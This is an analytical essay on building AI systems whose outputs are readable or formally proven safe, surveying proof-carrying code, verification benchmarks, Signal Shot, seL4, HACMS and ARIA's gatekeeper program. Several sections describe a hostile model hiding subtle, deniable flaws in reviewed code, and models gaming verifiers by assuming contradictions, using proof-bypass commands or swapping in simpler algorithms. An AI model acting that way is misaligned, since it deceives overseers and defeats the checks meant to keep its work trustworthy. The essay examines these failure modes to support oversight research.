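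This is weak evidence about constructability, in either direction. The proposal relies on huge amounts of AI labor, but here two researchers did the most tedious part themselves and used models from early 2024. Better models might sort the segments easily and try thousands of other ways to divide up a flower. But a daisy is an easy case, because anyone can point to its petals. It is much less clear what the parts of a sarcastic remark would be. The researchers also had the AI model Claude extend a scheme of parts to fit new pictures one at a time, and the scheme grew in proportion to the number of pictures. It would soon be too long to read unless the model could also condense it.

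### Flaws hidden in readable code

Skalse acknowledges that, in practice, developers must be able to get the builder to write code without backdoors that they can't detect. This is a large concession, since the appeal of his argument was that nobody would have to trust the builder. Segerie and Gédéon's working hypothesis is that they can neglect deep deception, in which a model only pretends to cooperate. They think people probably overestimate this danger. For a general superhuman system, the only protection they know of is formal proof inside a giant simulation.

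Readable code can contain a serious flaw even when each line looks correct on its own. Suppose one rule in a dosing program halves the dose for patients with weak kidneys, and another rule, much further down, recalculates the dose from body weight for patients over 80. A doctor would approve of either rule alone. But the second undoes the halving, so an 85-year-old with weak kidneys gets twice the safe dose. A malicious programmer might choose this flaw because a careless one could easily write it, so even a reader who found it could not tell whether it was intended. A proof that no patient with weak kidneys ever gets more than half the standard dose would rule the flaw out, but someone would have to think to ask for that proof.

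Reviewers' past success is a poor guide to how often they would catch a deliberate flaw. If they find 90% of ordinary mistakes, a program that starts with ten will be released with one left, on average. A hostile model needs only one flaw to get past review, and it may have learned from public records of old bugs which kinds reviewers usually miss.

Such a builder would also take a risk, because one obviously deliberate backdoor would discredit everything else it had written. Developers can increase that risk by having unrelated models write the same program separately and investigating every input on which the versions disagree. They can also reject any special case that has no clear purpose. These precautions would probably catch clumsy attempts, but nobody knows how many skillful ones they would catch. People who only read and test the builder's code therefore still have to trust the builder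 to some degree.

Skalse is also optimistic because writing software is a limited task. He argues that a builder can do it without lasting goals, so it could be much more like a tool than an agent acting in the world. This argument was more convincing in 2023, when models mostly wrote short pieces of code on request. The agents that wrote a compiler worked on it for two weeks. A system that works for that long has to keep pursuing an aim and find ways around obstacles, although it might well drop the aim when the job is done.

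### Whether the labor comes in time

The researcher Thane Ruthenis, in *Research Agenda* (2025), wants a readable model of the world in symbolic language, which would be much broader than a medical program. People would study it much as they study a large codebase or a physics textbook, and could use it to find out, for example, how to enhance human intelligence or make AI safe. The model itself would pursue no goals.

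Ruthenis hopes to get a transparent program through compression. A table of how far a stone has fallen at each of ten thousand moments fills many pages, but the formula *d* = ½*gt*² reproduces all of it. Similarly, the shortest description of a large and varied set of data should consist of general concepts, each stated once. Ruthenis would measure length in a language people can read, such as Python, so a neural network would count as a very long description because each of its numbers adds to the total. He thinks earlier symbolic methods failed because they also searched for the answer by stepping from one symbolic structure to the next, which is a bad way to learn. His plan requires only the result to be symbolic.

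One commenter objected that powerful predictors have to be complex, citing a theorem by the AI researcher Shane Legg. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is also too complex for anyone to hold in mind, yet people can use it because they can find the part they need. That is a good answer for someone looking up a fact, but not for an auditor looking for a planted flaw, which could be in any article.

Another objection, which applies equally to Skalse's proposal and to constructability, was about timing. Making powerful AI readable takes a lot of skilled labor, whereas making opaque AI more powerful takes mostly computing. Developers can add computing faster than they can add skilled people, so they get a better return from opaque models. Labor will scale as computing does only when AI can do the research itself, and by then, the commenter argued, AI will be able to do almost every other job too.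 The commenter thought readable AI might be a good project for AI systems to take on at that point, but a poor one for human researchers now.

Ruthenis answered that his plan needs little human labor. Automated methods that improve with more computing would do everything except the last step, in which people make sense of the finished model. He said the labor for that step would be negligible compared with what goes into making language models ten times larger. The commenter doubted that anyone could automate the other steps without first automating AI research as a whole.

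Programming labor has since become cheap, well before AI could do almost every job. But people already knew what the AI-written compiler and compression library should do, and could test whether they did it. Nobody has a comparable description of a readable program that matches a large network at open-ended work, and producing one is a research problem. The objection is therefore much weaker against bounded programs, but not against Ruthenis's world model.

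A model that can write a readable replacement for a large network can probably also hide a flaw in the replacement. By the time such a model exists, its owner could earn money by having it do the work directly. The replacement might also be much worse than the network. Another commenter guessed, with huge uncertainty, that a world model as readable to people as their own knowledge would be about as useful as an opaque model four generations older.

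Skalse's later comments suggest aiming for a narrower world model. When asked whether a readable world model as smart as GPT-3 would be useful, he said it would reveal a lot about how to program thinking but would not help much in proving other systems safe. GPT-3's abilities were wide but shallow, and most proofs of safety would need deep knowledge of a narrow subject. For instance, a detailed enough model of the human body might let people prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, even if the model covered nothing else.

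## Tegmark's plan to turn learned knowledge into proven code

People who read a builder model's code can miss a carefully hidden flaw, so Skalse's proposal still requires some trust in the builder. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose relying on proof instead. In their plan, AI discovers algorithms and knowledge, then writes them up as *proof-carrying code*, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. The idea comes from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Makers of powerful hardware would adopt a worldwide standard under which their machines run only proof-carrying code.

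Neural networks would discover the knowledge, but people generally wouldn't deploy them, because their inner workings look far too messy to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro expected this part to be controversial. In his November 2025 talk, Tegmark kept the discovery and export steps but left out the hardware.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the exported code to perform worse than the network. They argue that networks succeed because they are easy to train. Slightly changing one of a network's numbers only slightly changes its error, so training can improve the network in many small steps, but a slight change to a Python program usually breaks it, so searching directly for good programs is much harder. Once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as well.

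The plan is convincing when the network has learned a compact algorithm. A network that has learned to add does thousands of multiplications for each sum, while a processor needs one instruction. The plan is less convincing for recognizing faces, because nobody knows whether that skill has a description much shorter than the network itself. If it doesn't, the exported code would be the same arithmetic in another notation, and proving anything about it would be just as hard.

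The AI could write down what it knows, as physicists did when they turned a feeling for how things fall into equations. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that this may take human-level intelligence, since humans are the only species that does it fairly well. Some researchers say it would be too late once AI reached that level. Alternatively, another AI could extract the algorithm from the trained network's numbers, but that would need interpretability methods far stronger than those available in 2023.

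### Whether the exportable share grows

Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. He argues that cats can't code and people can code a modest fraction of what they know, so an AI close to superintelligence should be very good at it. If he is right, more capable networks will be easier to replace with code.

Two species are weak evidence for a trend. People often get better at a task without getting better at explaining it, and fluent speakers follow grammar rules they couldn't state. The exportable share could also fall while the exportable amount rises. Suppose one network has 100 skills and can export 30, and its successor has 1,000 and can export 200. The exportable share drops from 30% to 20%, and a company that deployed only the code would give up 800 skills instead of 70.

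Tegmark and Omohundro sketch an experiment to test whether extraction works for skills that a short program is known to perform. Engineers would use a known algorithm, such as the sorting method Quicksort, to produce pairs of unsorted and sorted lists. They would train a network on these pairs and give it to researchers, who would try to recover the algorithm, or an equivalent one, from the network.

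Testing the conjecture would require skills that nobody has managed to program well. Several generations of models could each write a program for every skill on a list, and testers would compare each program's performance with that of the model that wrote it. If Tegmark is right, the gap should shrink with each generation, even as the testers add new skills that the models acquire. The flower recognizer that Segerie and Gédéon built from parts was a small experiment of this kind. It did much worse than an ordinary network, but they did much of the work by hand. Vericoding benchmarks don't settle the matter, because the people who set the problems generally already knew an algorithm for each one.

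### From a specification to a checked program

One task in the benchmark that Bursuc and colleagues published in September 2025 is to add two binary numbers. The specification represents a number as a list of digits with the ones place first. The value of a list is its first digit plus twice the value of the rest, so 1, 1 stands for 3 and 1, 0, 1 stands for 5. If both inputs contain only 0s and 1s, the output must also contain only 0s and 1s, and

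value(output) = value(first input) + value(second input).

For 3 + 5, the list 0, 0, 0, 1 is a correct answer. Without the condition on the digits, a list containing only the item 8 would also be correct, because its value is 8.

The AI receives this specification with blanks where the program and the proof should go. Software puts the AI's text into the blanks, so the AI can't edit the specification. The software also searches the text for known ways to bypass the proof, such as Lean's command "sorry", which makes Lean accept a statement without proof. The verifier then checks the result. If it finds an error, the AI gets the error message and tries again, up to five times for most tasks.

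Bursuc and colleagues used three languages. In Dafny, an automatic solver does much of the proving, and the AI adds hints where the solver gets stuck. Verus works similarly for programs in Rust, a language that many companies use for security-critical software. Lean requires a more explicit proof, which its small core checks. Tegmark's description of a proof checker short enough for anyone to trust therefore fits Lean much better than Dafny. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlgoVeri* that relying on Dafny also means trusting its solver, a massive program with a history of bugs.

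The same task can be harder in one language than in another. In Lean, the AI could turn both lists into whole numbers, add them and turn the sum back into a list, because Lean's whole numbers have no size limit. Rust's built-in numbers have a fixed size, so a long enough list would overflow them. The AI would have to add digit by digit and prove that its code handles every carry correctly. Bursuc and colleagues think such machine-level details partly explain why models did worse in Verus than in Dafny.

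Finding a proof means searching through a huge number of candidates. If each step offers two choices, a 40-step proof has 2^40 candidates, about a trillion. Tegmark and Omohundro note that splitting a proof into smaller goals greatly shrinks the search. Two separate 20-step proofs have only about two million candidates in total. Good programmers already divide their work this way, which is one reason to expect AI to get good at proving things about programs.

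### How well models write proofs

AI has since become very good at proving programs correct. When VeriContest, a benchmark of problems from programming competitions, was published in May 2026, the best model tested, GPT-5.5, could prove 14% of the programs correct on its first attempt. That October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems about 1,007 Rust programs that the team derived from the benchmark. The run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792, and half the proofs took 3.4 minutes or less.

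One of the programs reverses the digits of a number, so that 123 becomes 321, and returns 0 if the result doesn't fit into 32 bits. It repeatedly takes the last digit off the old number and adds it to the end of the new one. The old and new numbers go from (123, 0) to (12, 3), then (1, 32), then (0, 321). Opus 5.5 based its proof on a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true each time the program repeats its loop. The invariant here was that finishing the reversal from the current state gives the right answer. This is true at the start, and each pass preserves it. At the end nothing is left to reverse, so the program's answer must be right. The model needed about two minutes and three official checks.

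The jump from 14% to 100% overstates the progress because Opus 5.5 could submit each proof up to 40 times, try out drafts in between, and consult worked examples. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran a test closer to the original, in Verus, on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. Opus 5.5 solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. It may have seen the published Verus proofs in training, but nobody had written Lean proofs of these theorems before. Among small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of the sample theorems it tried, while its successor Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every setting but the lowest.

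The researchers work for Asymptotic, a verification company, and were testing its product. The proofs also concern a Lean translation of each Rust program. The team ran a sample of the translations on 19,555 test cases and found no differences from the originals, so confidence that the proofs apply to the Rust programs rests partly on testing. Most importantly, the model received both the specification and the program and only had to write the proof.

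VeriContest had measured the other steps with GPT-5.5. Given an English description, the model wrote a correct program 92% of the time and an acceptable specification 48% of the time. It got the program, specification and proof all right only 5% of the time, roughly the product of the three separate rates. With perfect proofs and no other improvement, that product would be about 45%, and nearly all the failures would come from bad specifications. Newer models probably write better specifications too, but specifications are still where errors are likely to remain.

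Bursuc and colleagues had set a broader task, in which models had to write both the program and its proof. They collected 12,504 specifications from programming exercises, earlier verification benchmarks and the documentation of mathematical software, and used AI to translate many of them between languages. Most tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. In their headline results, models solved 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, but a task counted as solved if any of nine models solved it.

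The same issue affects Tegmark's claim that AI had improved from 68% to 96% in a year at proving existing programs correct. The 68% is for one model, while the 96% is for several combined. The best single model reached 89%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, adds that this test only requires models to restore missing hints in a finished Dafny program.

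*AlgoVeri* contains 77 textbook algorithms, each with the same specification in all three languages. Most models could revise an answer up to 15 times, but GPT-5.3 Codex, OpenAI's coding model, was limited to 8 rounds. Another language model then judged whether each verified program implemented the algorithm the task called for.

| Result | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues: any of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
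| Bursuc and colleagues: best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues: GPT-5.3 Codex, verified | 49.4% | 14.3% | 23.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues: GPT-5.3 Codex, verified and judged correct | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues: Gemini-3 Flash, verified and judged correct | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

Much of the gap between the two benchmarks comes from combining nine models. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rest to easy tasks in the earlier benchmark. Many of the algorithms in their own benchmark require a proof about a whole data structure. A red-black tree, for example, keeps data in order and colors each item red or black, and every path from the top to the bottom must pass the same number of black items. It is fairly easy to prove that one small rearrangement keeps the data in order, but much harder to prove that an insertion preserves the black count on every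 path.

The models tested in *AlgoVeri* also often failed for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. They kept making syntax and type errors in Verus, and in Lean they cited theorems that don't exist. More practice and feedback should fix such errors, and Opus 5.5's results suggest that they largely have. Opus 5.5 would probably do far better on *AlgoVeri* than the models in the table, but this is uncertain because it would also have to invent the program.

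AI can also write proofs about software that people use. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) describe in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* how their company translated production cryptographic code into Lean and had two AI systems fill in the proofs.

### Meeting the letter of a specification

The verifier accepted GPT-5.3 Codex's Lean answers to 18 of the 77 problems in *AlgoVeri*, but the judging model rejected half of those answers. Zhao and colleagues found two kinds of trick in the models' answers.

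Some models had the verifier assume a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the verifier accepts any claim. A search for forbidden commands will catch most of this outright cheating, as Bursuc and colleagues' software did.

Other models wrote a correct program that was simpler than the one requested. For example, the usual specification of sorting doesn't limit running time, so both bubble sort and merge sort satisfy it. On a million items, bubble sort can need about 500 billion comparisons, while merge sort needs about 20 million. The judging model detected such substitutions, but its judgments are not proofs, so the filtered scores are less certain than the verifier's.

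Programs can score highly on verification even when almost nothing about them has been proven. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced another team's method with Claude Opus 4.7 and found that Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the output should be. For these, Dafny had confirmed only basic properties, such as that the program would eventually stop. The examples the model was given to imitate also lacked such a statement, so leaving it out wasn't cheating.

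Vempaty and colleagues had built a quick check for their own system that tests whether at least one proven condition refers to the separately written specification. When they applied it to the other team's method, only 1.9% of the accepted programs passed. The check is crude, because a program can state a good requirement without referring to the specification file, and a requirement that does refer to it can still be weak. To illustrate a weak requirement, they use a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification only requires an answer of at least 0, a program that always returns 0 meets it, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

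Every verified program in their own system has to pass this check, but 11% of the verified programs in one Rust benchmark and 15% in another still failed hidden tests. If the tests and tools were sound, most of those programs probably met a specification that didn't express what the user wanted.

### Checking the specification

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of specifications and AI to help them leave nothing out. Experts also make mistakes in specifications, as the weak ones in Bursuc and colleagues' sample show. Zhao and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Harmonic of errors in 10% of the specifications in Verina, a benchmark that its creators had validated with tests.

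Errors also occur in software that developers present as verified. Symbolic Software (2026) reported that libcrux, a cryptographic library, contained a wrong assumption about what certain processor instructions do. A proof that relies on a false assumption can reach a false conclusion. The firm is a persistent critic of the library's developer and had already published eight vulnerabilities in its code. Still, the developer has fixed two other errors from the same report, both in the running code.

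VeriContest checks a specification by running it on examples. A good specification of "largest number" should accept 7 for the list 5, 3, 7, and reject 0, 5 and 8. These tests can reveal that a specification is too weak, which a proof cannot do, but only if somebody included a wrong answer that the specification accepts. Some specifications cannot be run because they make a claim about infinitely many values. When Serbanuta and colleagues restated VeriContest's specifications for their own tool, the test suites could validate only 658 of the 1,007. An AI agent reviewed the others, in part by sampling, and reported no wrong ones. Its review is useful evidence, but it relies on an AI's judgment, which proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

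For some of their hardest problems, Zhao and colleagues proved that each condition was free of contradictions and that dropping any one of them would allow unwanted behavior, as dropping the permutation condition would for sorting. These proofs can't show that the list of conditions is complete.

The most reliable specifications are ones that people agreed on for other reasons. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes specifications that follow public encryption standards step by step. Experts have already reviewed these standards, and an auditor can compare them with the specifications side by side.

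Medical judgment, as in Skalse's example, has no comparable standard, and writing one would require solving the hardest part of the problem. People can specify limits, such as symptoms that must always lead to a referral, but a program can stay within all of them and still perform badly as a doctor.

This is a serious problem for the plan, because the skills that Tegmark and Omohundro most want to export are often the hardest to specify. They mention that learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code, but no formula defines a good translation. Developers could specify that the program must always give the same output as the network, but a program proven to do so would reproduce all of the network's mistakes and hidden tendencies. The plan therefore works best for tasks with a clear standard of success, many of which already had decent programs.

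Zac Hatfield-Dodds reaches a similar conclusion in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety, partly because verified software alone couldn't compete with generally capable AI. That is a reason to expect companies to keep their general models, but a weaker reason against using a proven program for a task that has a good specification.

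### Proofs about the physical world

Tegmark and Omohundro also want proofs about machines. In their plan, a drone wouldn't fly and a DNA synthesizer wouldn't run without a proof of safety. In a December 2023 talk, Tegmark said he wanted harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics".

They argue that every safe system must have such a proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of safety exists, some sequence of events leads to harm, and a hostile superintelligence may find it. The argument holds in principle for a mathematical model of the computer. But the proof could be far too long to find or store, since a machine with only one kilobyte of memory has 2^8,192 possible states. The proof would also cover only the model, and real hardware can behave differently.

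Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is mainly about this second problem. He criticizes Tegmark and Omohundro's paper as well as guaranteed safe AI, a related research program that would check an AI's actions against a mathematical model of the world. His first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that its software wouldn't fail because of certain internal bugs, but they had proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

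Dickson then considers how to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless. He thinks a precise answer would require simulating a virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complex. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Google researchers spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes, enough to fill over a thousand laptops. Advanced AI might eventually help, but Dickson expects that help to come too late. Tegmark and Omohundro have a similar fear, that networks will learn to export their knowledge too late.

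The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), had raised a more basic doubt that any proof about the real world assumes current physics, which physicists may revise.

One commenter replied that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than his opponents had made. They had proposed synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating anybody. The reply is fair, but the proof it describes would have limits. Suppose the synthesizer's program compares each order with a list of forbidden sequences. Engineers can prove that the program never passes a listed sequence to the machinery, but not that the list includes every dangerous sequence or that nobody will rewire the machine.

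Another reply accepted most of Dickson's specific points but not his conclusion, because it expected AI systems to become much better at mathematics soon and society to face much stronger attackers. The VeriContest results show that the prediction about mathematics has held up well, but better proofs don't provide the missing biological knowledge.

Dickson's critique limits what a proof about a delivered program can guarantee, but the proof is still useful. A proof about the rocket guidance program would hold for a mathematical model of the rocket, and engineers would still have to compare that model with real flights. If an AI agent flew the rocket instead, they would have to do the same without the benefit of a proof.

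### The Signal project

A messaging app is a better subject for proof because most of what people want from it concerns information. In November 2025, Tegmark said his team was verifying Signal and that it would be the first formally verified messaging app. Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the nonprofit that develops Lean then launched Signal Shot, a project to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation. It was publicly announced in April 2026, according to *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk by Lean's chief architect. More than 100 million people rely on Signal. Cryspen, a verification company that plans to contribute, describes the project in *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) as a challenge to the community. *Signal Shot Pre-Launch* (2026) compares it with the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which mathematicians checked a difficult modern proof in Lean.

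In the slides for *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, Tegmark (2026) divides the work as he and Omohundro proposed. People are responsible for the specifications, and coding agents may write the proofs. Lean checks that the proofs are correct, and people check that others will be able to read and maintain them.

One example in the slides is a routine for numbers too large for a processor to handle in one piece, so the program stores each as five 64-bit parts. The code is optimized for speed, and a reader can't easily see whether it is correct. Its specification is short. The output must leave the same remainder as the input when divided by a certain prime, and each of the five parts must stay below a stated limit.

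Thousands of such proofs wouldn't show that an eavesdropper can't read a message. To show that, researchers have to describe the protocol and the attacker's abilities mathematically, and prove that the attacker can't learn the secret. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes formal analyses already done on two parts of the protocol that are meant to resist future quantum computers. A later stage of Signal Shot would connect the two levels of proof by showing that the Rust code carries out the protocol. After that, the team plans to verify how the app manages sessions and how the separate protocols work together. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that it is quite easy to specify that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials, but the Signal plan gives a better idea of what it takes to connect such a specification to working code.

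In April 2026, most of this was still a plan, and the slides included a request for the audience to help fill in specifications and proofs. The Beneficial AI Foundation's undated progress page, *Formally Verifying Dalek Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, covers a widely used library, the source of the example above. Of the 607 functions listed, 84 had a specification and 43 (about 7%) had a complete proof. Models now write proofs so quickly that the remaining specifications may well take longer than the remaining proofs.

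The Beneficial AI Foundation is also verifying the same library in Lean, and it sometimes alters the Rust code so that its tools can translate it. The team records each change in a public file. An auditor would have to read that file too, because a proof about the altered code doesn't automatically apply to the original.

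## Verified software as public research: seL4, HACMS and ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The Signal team hopes that AI will write many of its proofs. Earlier teams wrote theirs by hand, and the best-documented case is seL4, a microkernel that researchers in Sydney proved correct in 2009. A microkernel is the core part of an operating system that must run with full control of the hardware. It controls which memory each program may use and passes messages between programs. A flaw in it can undermine every program that runs on it.

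seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The 2009 proof, written entirely by people and checked by a machine, covers 7,500 of the lines of C. It is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code it covers.

The design and code of seL4 took about 2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. About 9 of those 20 went into general tools and libraries that later projects could use, and 11 went into the proof itself. The team expected that proving a second, similar kernel would take about 6 person-years.

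### Why the proof took so long

The team described the kernel at three levels. The top level states what each operation does but not how, the middle level is detailed enough to run, and the bottom level is the C code. The team proved that every step the C code can take matches a step the middle level allows, and that the middle level matches the top level in the same way. Most properties proved about the short top level therefore also hold for the C code.

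Most of the effort went into proving more than 150 invariants, statements that must be true before and after every operation, rather than into matching the steps. One invariant is that every reference the kernel might follow leads to an object of the expected type. Since each operation has to preserve all the invariants, the effort needed to verify a change depends less on its length than on how much of the kernel it affects. One new operation, which bundled several existing ones, took less than a week to prove. A new kind of single-use permission for answering messages changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year, because it broke assumptions that other parts of the kernel relied on.

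CompCert, a compiler proven correct at about the same time, took much less labor. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, estimate 3 person-years, though a later estimate is 6. They suggest two reasons for the difference. A correct compiler is easy to specify, since its output must behave as the original program does, whereas a correct microkernel has no short specification. A compiler also works in separate passes, more than ten in CompCert, and each can have its own proof.

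An AI that writes both the program and the proof could structure the program so that it is easy to verify. Fisher and colleagues advise developing the two together, because people who verify existing code must first work out what its programmers intended. The Signal team has the harder job, since its Rust code already exists.

The proof also uncovered 144 defects in the C code, many of them simple typing errors. Testing and use in student projects had already found 16 others before the team began the proof. But seL4 was then a new research system, and software with years of commercial use would probably have had fewer simple errors left to find.

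The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware worked correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes later proofs that the machine code correctly implements the C code and that the kernel enforces its access rules. The first of these removes the need to trust the compiler. By 2017, the whole proof had grown to about 480,000 lines.

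### HACMS

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, used seL4 in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program to build vehicles that attackers could not take over remotely. Fisher and colleagues wrote the main account of the results. Fisher had led HACMS and her co-authors worked at DARPA, so their account is not an independent evaluation.

Before the researchers changed anything, professional attackers spent six weeks on each vehicle with full access to its source code and documentation. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They connected to one small quadcopter while it was flying, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

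The researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software. They wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language designed to prevent programs from reading or writing the wrong part of memory, an error that many attacks exploit. The new software was about 80,000 lines long, roughly ten times the size of seL4. The project was feasible because the team proved a few specific properties rather than the correctness of all the code. It proved that the software was memory-safe, that it discarded any message that was malformed or came from an unknown sender, and that any valid message that arrived would eventually reach the motor controls. The attackers had another six weeks with the source code and could not break in. The new software lacked a few of the old functions, including about a fifth of the satellite navigation.

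In the next phase, the researchers added an unverified program that processed camera images. It ran on Linux, an operating system far too large to prove correct, so they used seL4 to keep it in a separate compartment from the software that flew the vehicle. This time the attackers started inside the Linux compartment, with full control of it. They destroyed the camera program in mid-flight, but the quadcopter flew on normally. The researchers set up the Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can carry two pilots, in a similar way. Attackers could not break out of the compartment there either, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

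Six weeks without a break-in is good evidence of security, because the same kind of attack had succeeded against every vehicle at the start. It doesn't prove that a break-in is impossible, and the test excluded physical attacks and hardware faults. The second test is also relevant to the mixed programs that Skalse accepted, in which readable code surrounds a learned part. HACMS showed that a small proven program can limit the damage from a large unchecked one, although it could not make the camera program more accurate.

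In the last phase, the researchers added a program that keeps the helicopter inside a fixed area whatever its other software does, and proved the program correct. Malicious software could not make the helicopter leave the area, whether a disloyal mechanic loaded it or it came preinstalled on a camera.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The HACMS proofs were mostly about information, such as which messages a vehicle accepts. Many dangers from AI involve physical effects, so a proof about them also needs a mathematical description of the physical world. Guaranteed safe AI, the framework that Dickson criticized, has three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started a program called Safeguarded AI to build a working version of the framework. The program's first director, David Dalrymple,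 had helped write the framework.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed that a "gatekeeper" should let an AI system operate only with a proof that it will stay within agreed limits. One application it suggested was balancing a power grid. Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz (cycles per second), but the frequency falls when customers use more power than generators supply and rises when they use less. A large deviation can cause a blackout. An AI could, for example, control batteries that correct such deviations.

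The *world model* describes how the grid behaves. In a toy version, *x* is the deviation from 50 hertz. Every second the batteries remove a tenth of the deviation, and unexpected changes in supply and demand push it up or down by some amount *d*:

next *x* = 0.9*x* + *d*, where *d* is between −0.04 and 0.04.

The *safety specification* is that *x* must always stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

The *verifier* checks a proof that the specification holds in the world model. Here the proof is short. If *x* is at most 0.4, then the next *x* is at most 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.04 = 0.4. The same holds for negative deviations. A grid that starts within 0.4 hertz of its target therefore stays in that range and never reaches the limit of 0.5. The AI has to find the 0.4, but the verifier only has to do one multiplication and one addition. Dalrymple calls such evidence a *certificate*. For a real grid, the search could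 take an enormous amount of computing while the check stays simple.

All of this depends on *d* staying within 0.04. If *d* can reach 0.06, repeated pushes in the same direction can take a grid from 0.4 past the limit in seven seconds. The certificate would still be valid in the world model, but the world model would be wrong. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the world model, and wanted it written in a language they could understand. Auditors could compare the 0.04 with records of past disturbances, but the records cannot rule out a larger one in the future.

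He had two precautions against such errors. While the batteries are operating, a monitor would compare sensor readings with the world model, so that a push of 0.06 would raise an alarm. Whenever the gatekeeper could not verify the main controller, it would switch to a backup that performs less well but is safe in a wider range of situations.

Realistic specifications would involve probabilities. One of Dalrymple's examples limits the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Under this definition, a blackout that a storm would have caused anyway does not count against the controller. After outside experts commented on his first version, Dalrymple also decided to accept methods that are guaranteed to be right only as computation grows without limit. With those methods, the gatekeeper would rely on a good estimate rather than a proof.

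In this scheme, people audit the world model and the specification rather than the controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can read. The gatekeeper therefore suits tasks that engineers can describe mathematically but that no readable program does well. Dalrymple looked for applications that scientists already understood and could predict, and that were difficult mainly because they had many components. A power grid fits this description well, but Skalse's medical adviser fits it badly because nobody has a good enough mathematical model of a patient.

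Dalrymple also hoped to change how countries and companies compete over AI. In his simplified model, they would have reason to agree to use superhuman AI only inside such safeguards if the research took less than 15 years and the safeguarded systems delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. He thought a successful demonstration could convince people that both conditions were achievable. The thresholds come from his assumptions about the players' payoffs, so they are more illustrative than predictive.

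### Why ARIA changed the plan

ARIA gave Safeguarded AI £59 million and divided the program into tools, machine learning and applications. It planned to fund the machine-learning part through a single £18 million grant to a nonprofit organization, which would adapt leading AI models to write world models, find proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify. Grant applications were due by October 1, 2025.

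ARIA canceled the grant soon afterwards. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from that November, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities the grant was meant to create, and that he would probably have rejected all the applicants. When ARIA's technology chief asked why they didn't stop at once, they canceled the grant.

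The decision looks right for proof writing. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 5.5, which ARIA had not paid to train, produced its results on the VeriContest theorems. The decision is harder to judge for the rest of the grant's work, because better general models do not automatically produce neural controllers that are easy to verify, or backup controllers for a power grid.

ARIA later dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications too. According to the program's overview page, *Safeguarded AI*, the applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to provide AI than general chat access. The plan assumed that developers might keep the riskiest models from the public, but ARIA concluded that they had not. The physical projects already under way could finish. In one, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and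 built mathematical models of their work.

Nora Ammann, who had worked on the program from the beginning, took over as director. *Safeguarded AI*, her plan from May 2026, gives two reasons for the program's change of direction. The first is that AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million into tools. The second is that an international consensus on using gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the program would now concentrate on making society more resilient.

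The second, less technical reason is that a gatekeeper protects the world from dangerous AI only if nearly everyone with a powerful model uses one, since a single developer who refuses can still do the damage. A verified firewall protects whoever installs it, even if nobody else does. The new plan therefore needs much less cooperation, but it also offers less protection, because it only makes some targets harder to attack and doesn't stop developers from releasing whatever general agents they like.

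### Tools for fleets of AI agents

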